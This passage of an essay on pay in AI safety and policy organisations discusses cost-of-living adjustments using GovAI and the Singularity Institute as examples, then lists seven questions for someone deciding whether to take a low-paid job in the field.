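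Cost-of-living adjustments are harder to get right. GovAI's hiring associate would earn £74,000 to £85,000 in London, about a fifth less than in Washington. Adjusting pay by city makes sense when the employer wants staff in a particular place. GovAI, for example, strongly prefers staff to work in the office. The adjustment makes less sense for remote staff, who can choose to live somewhere expensive at the charity's expense. People asked why the Singularity Institute didn't leave the San Francisco Bay Area for somewhere cheaper, and the usual answer was that its contacts in the technology industry were worth the rent. An employer should pay more for an expensive city only if it benefits from having staff there.

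### Questions for someone weighing a low-paid job

The order of the questions matters because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. A person's finances come late, since being able to live on low pay is no reason to take a job that doesn't need doing.

1. Would anyone else soon do this work? If a frontier company has a commercial reason to do it within the year, look for work that companies will neglect, or for a post whose value lies in its independence.

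2. Am I good at it? A short paid trial, or the opinion of someone who has supervised the same kind of work, is better evidence than an interview. A candidate who isn't sure can take a fellowship or a fixed-term post first.

3. Who would get the job if I didn't? Ask the employer how many applicants it would be happy to hire, how long the post has been open and why. If the next candidate is nearly as good, the reason to accept low pay is weak, however easily one can bear it. If the post is empty because the employer can't decide whom to trust, find out what would convince it.

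4. Is pay what keeps other good people away, and could anyone raise it? If the employer or a donor could pay a better candidate enough, suggest that. If rules fix the salary, as at a government institute, a candidate who can live on it is worth much more.

5. What could I earn in a harmless job, and how much of it would I really give away? Compare those donations with what the work would gain from having me instead of the next-best hire. Use the amount one has actually given in past years as a guide, or a cautious guess if there is no record.

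6. What would the job cost me and the people who depend on me? Count spending over many years, including savings, and not only next year's salary. Check whether the job would mean selling shares or forfeiting ones not yet earned. Someone who can do the work but can't live on the pay should tell the employer so before refusing, since a few have room to make an exception.

7. How long would I stay, and what would make me leave? Shortages change, savings run out and people have children. It is easier to set a date for looking at the question again before starting than after two years, when leaving would feel like letting colleagues down.
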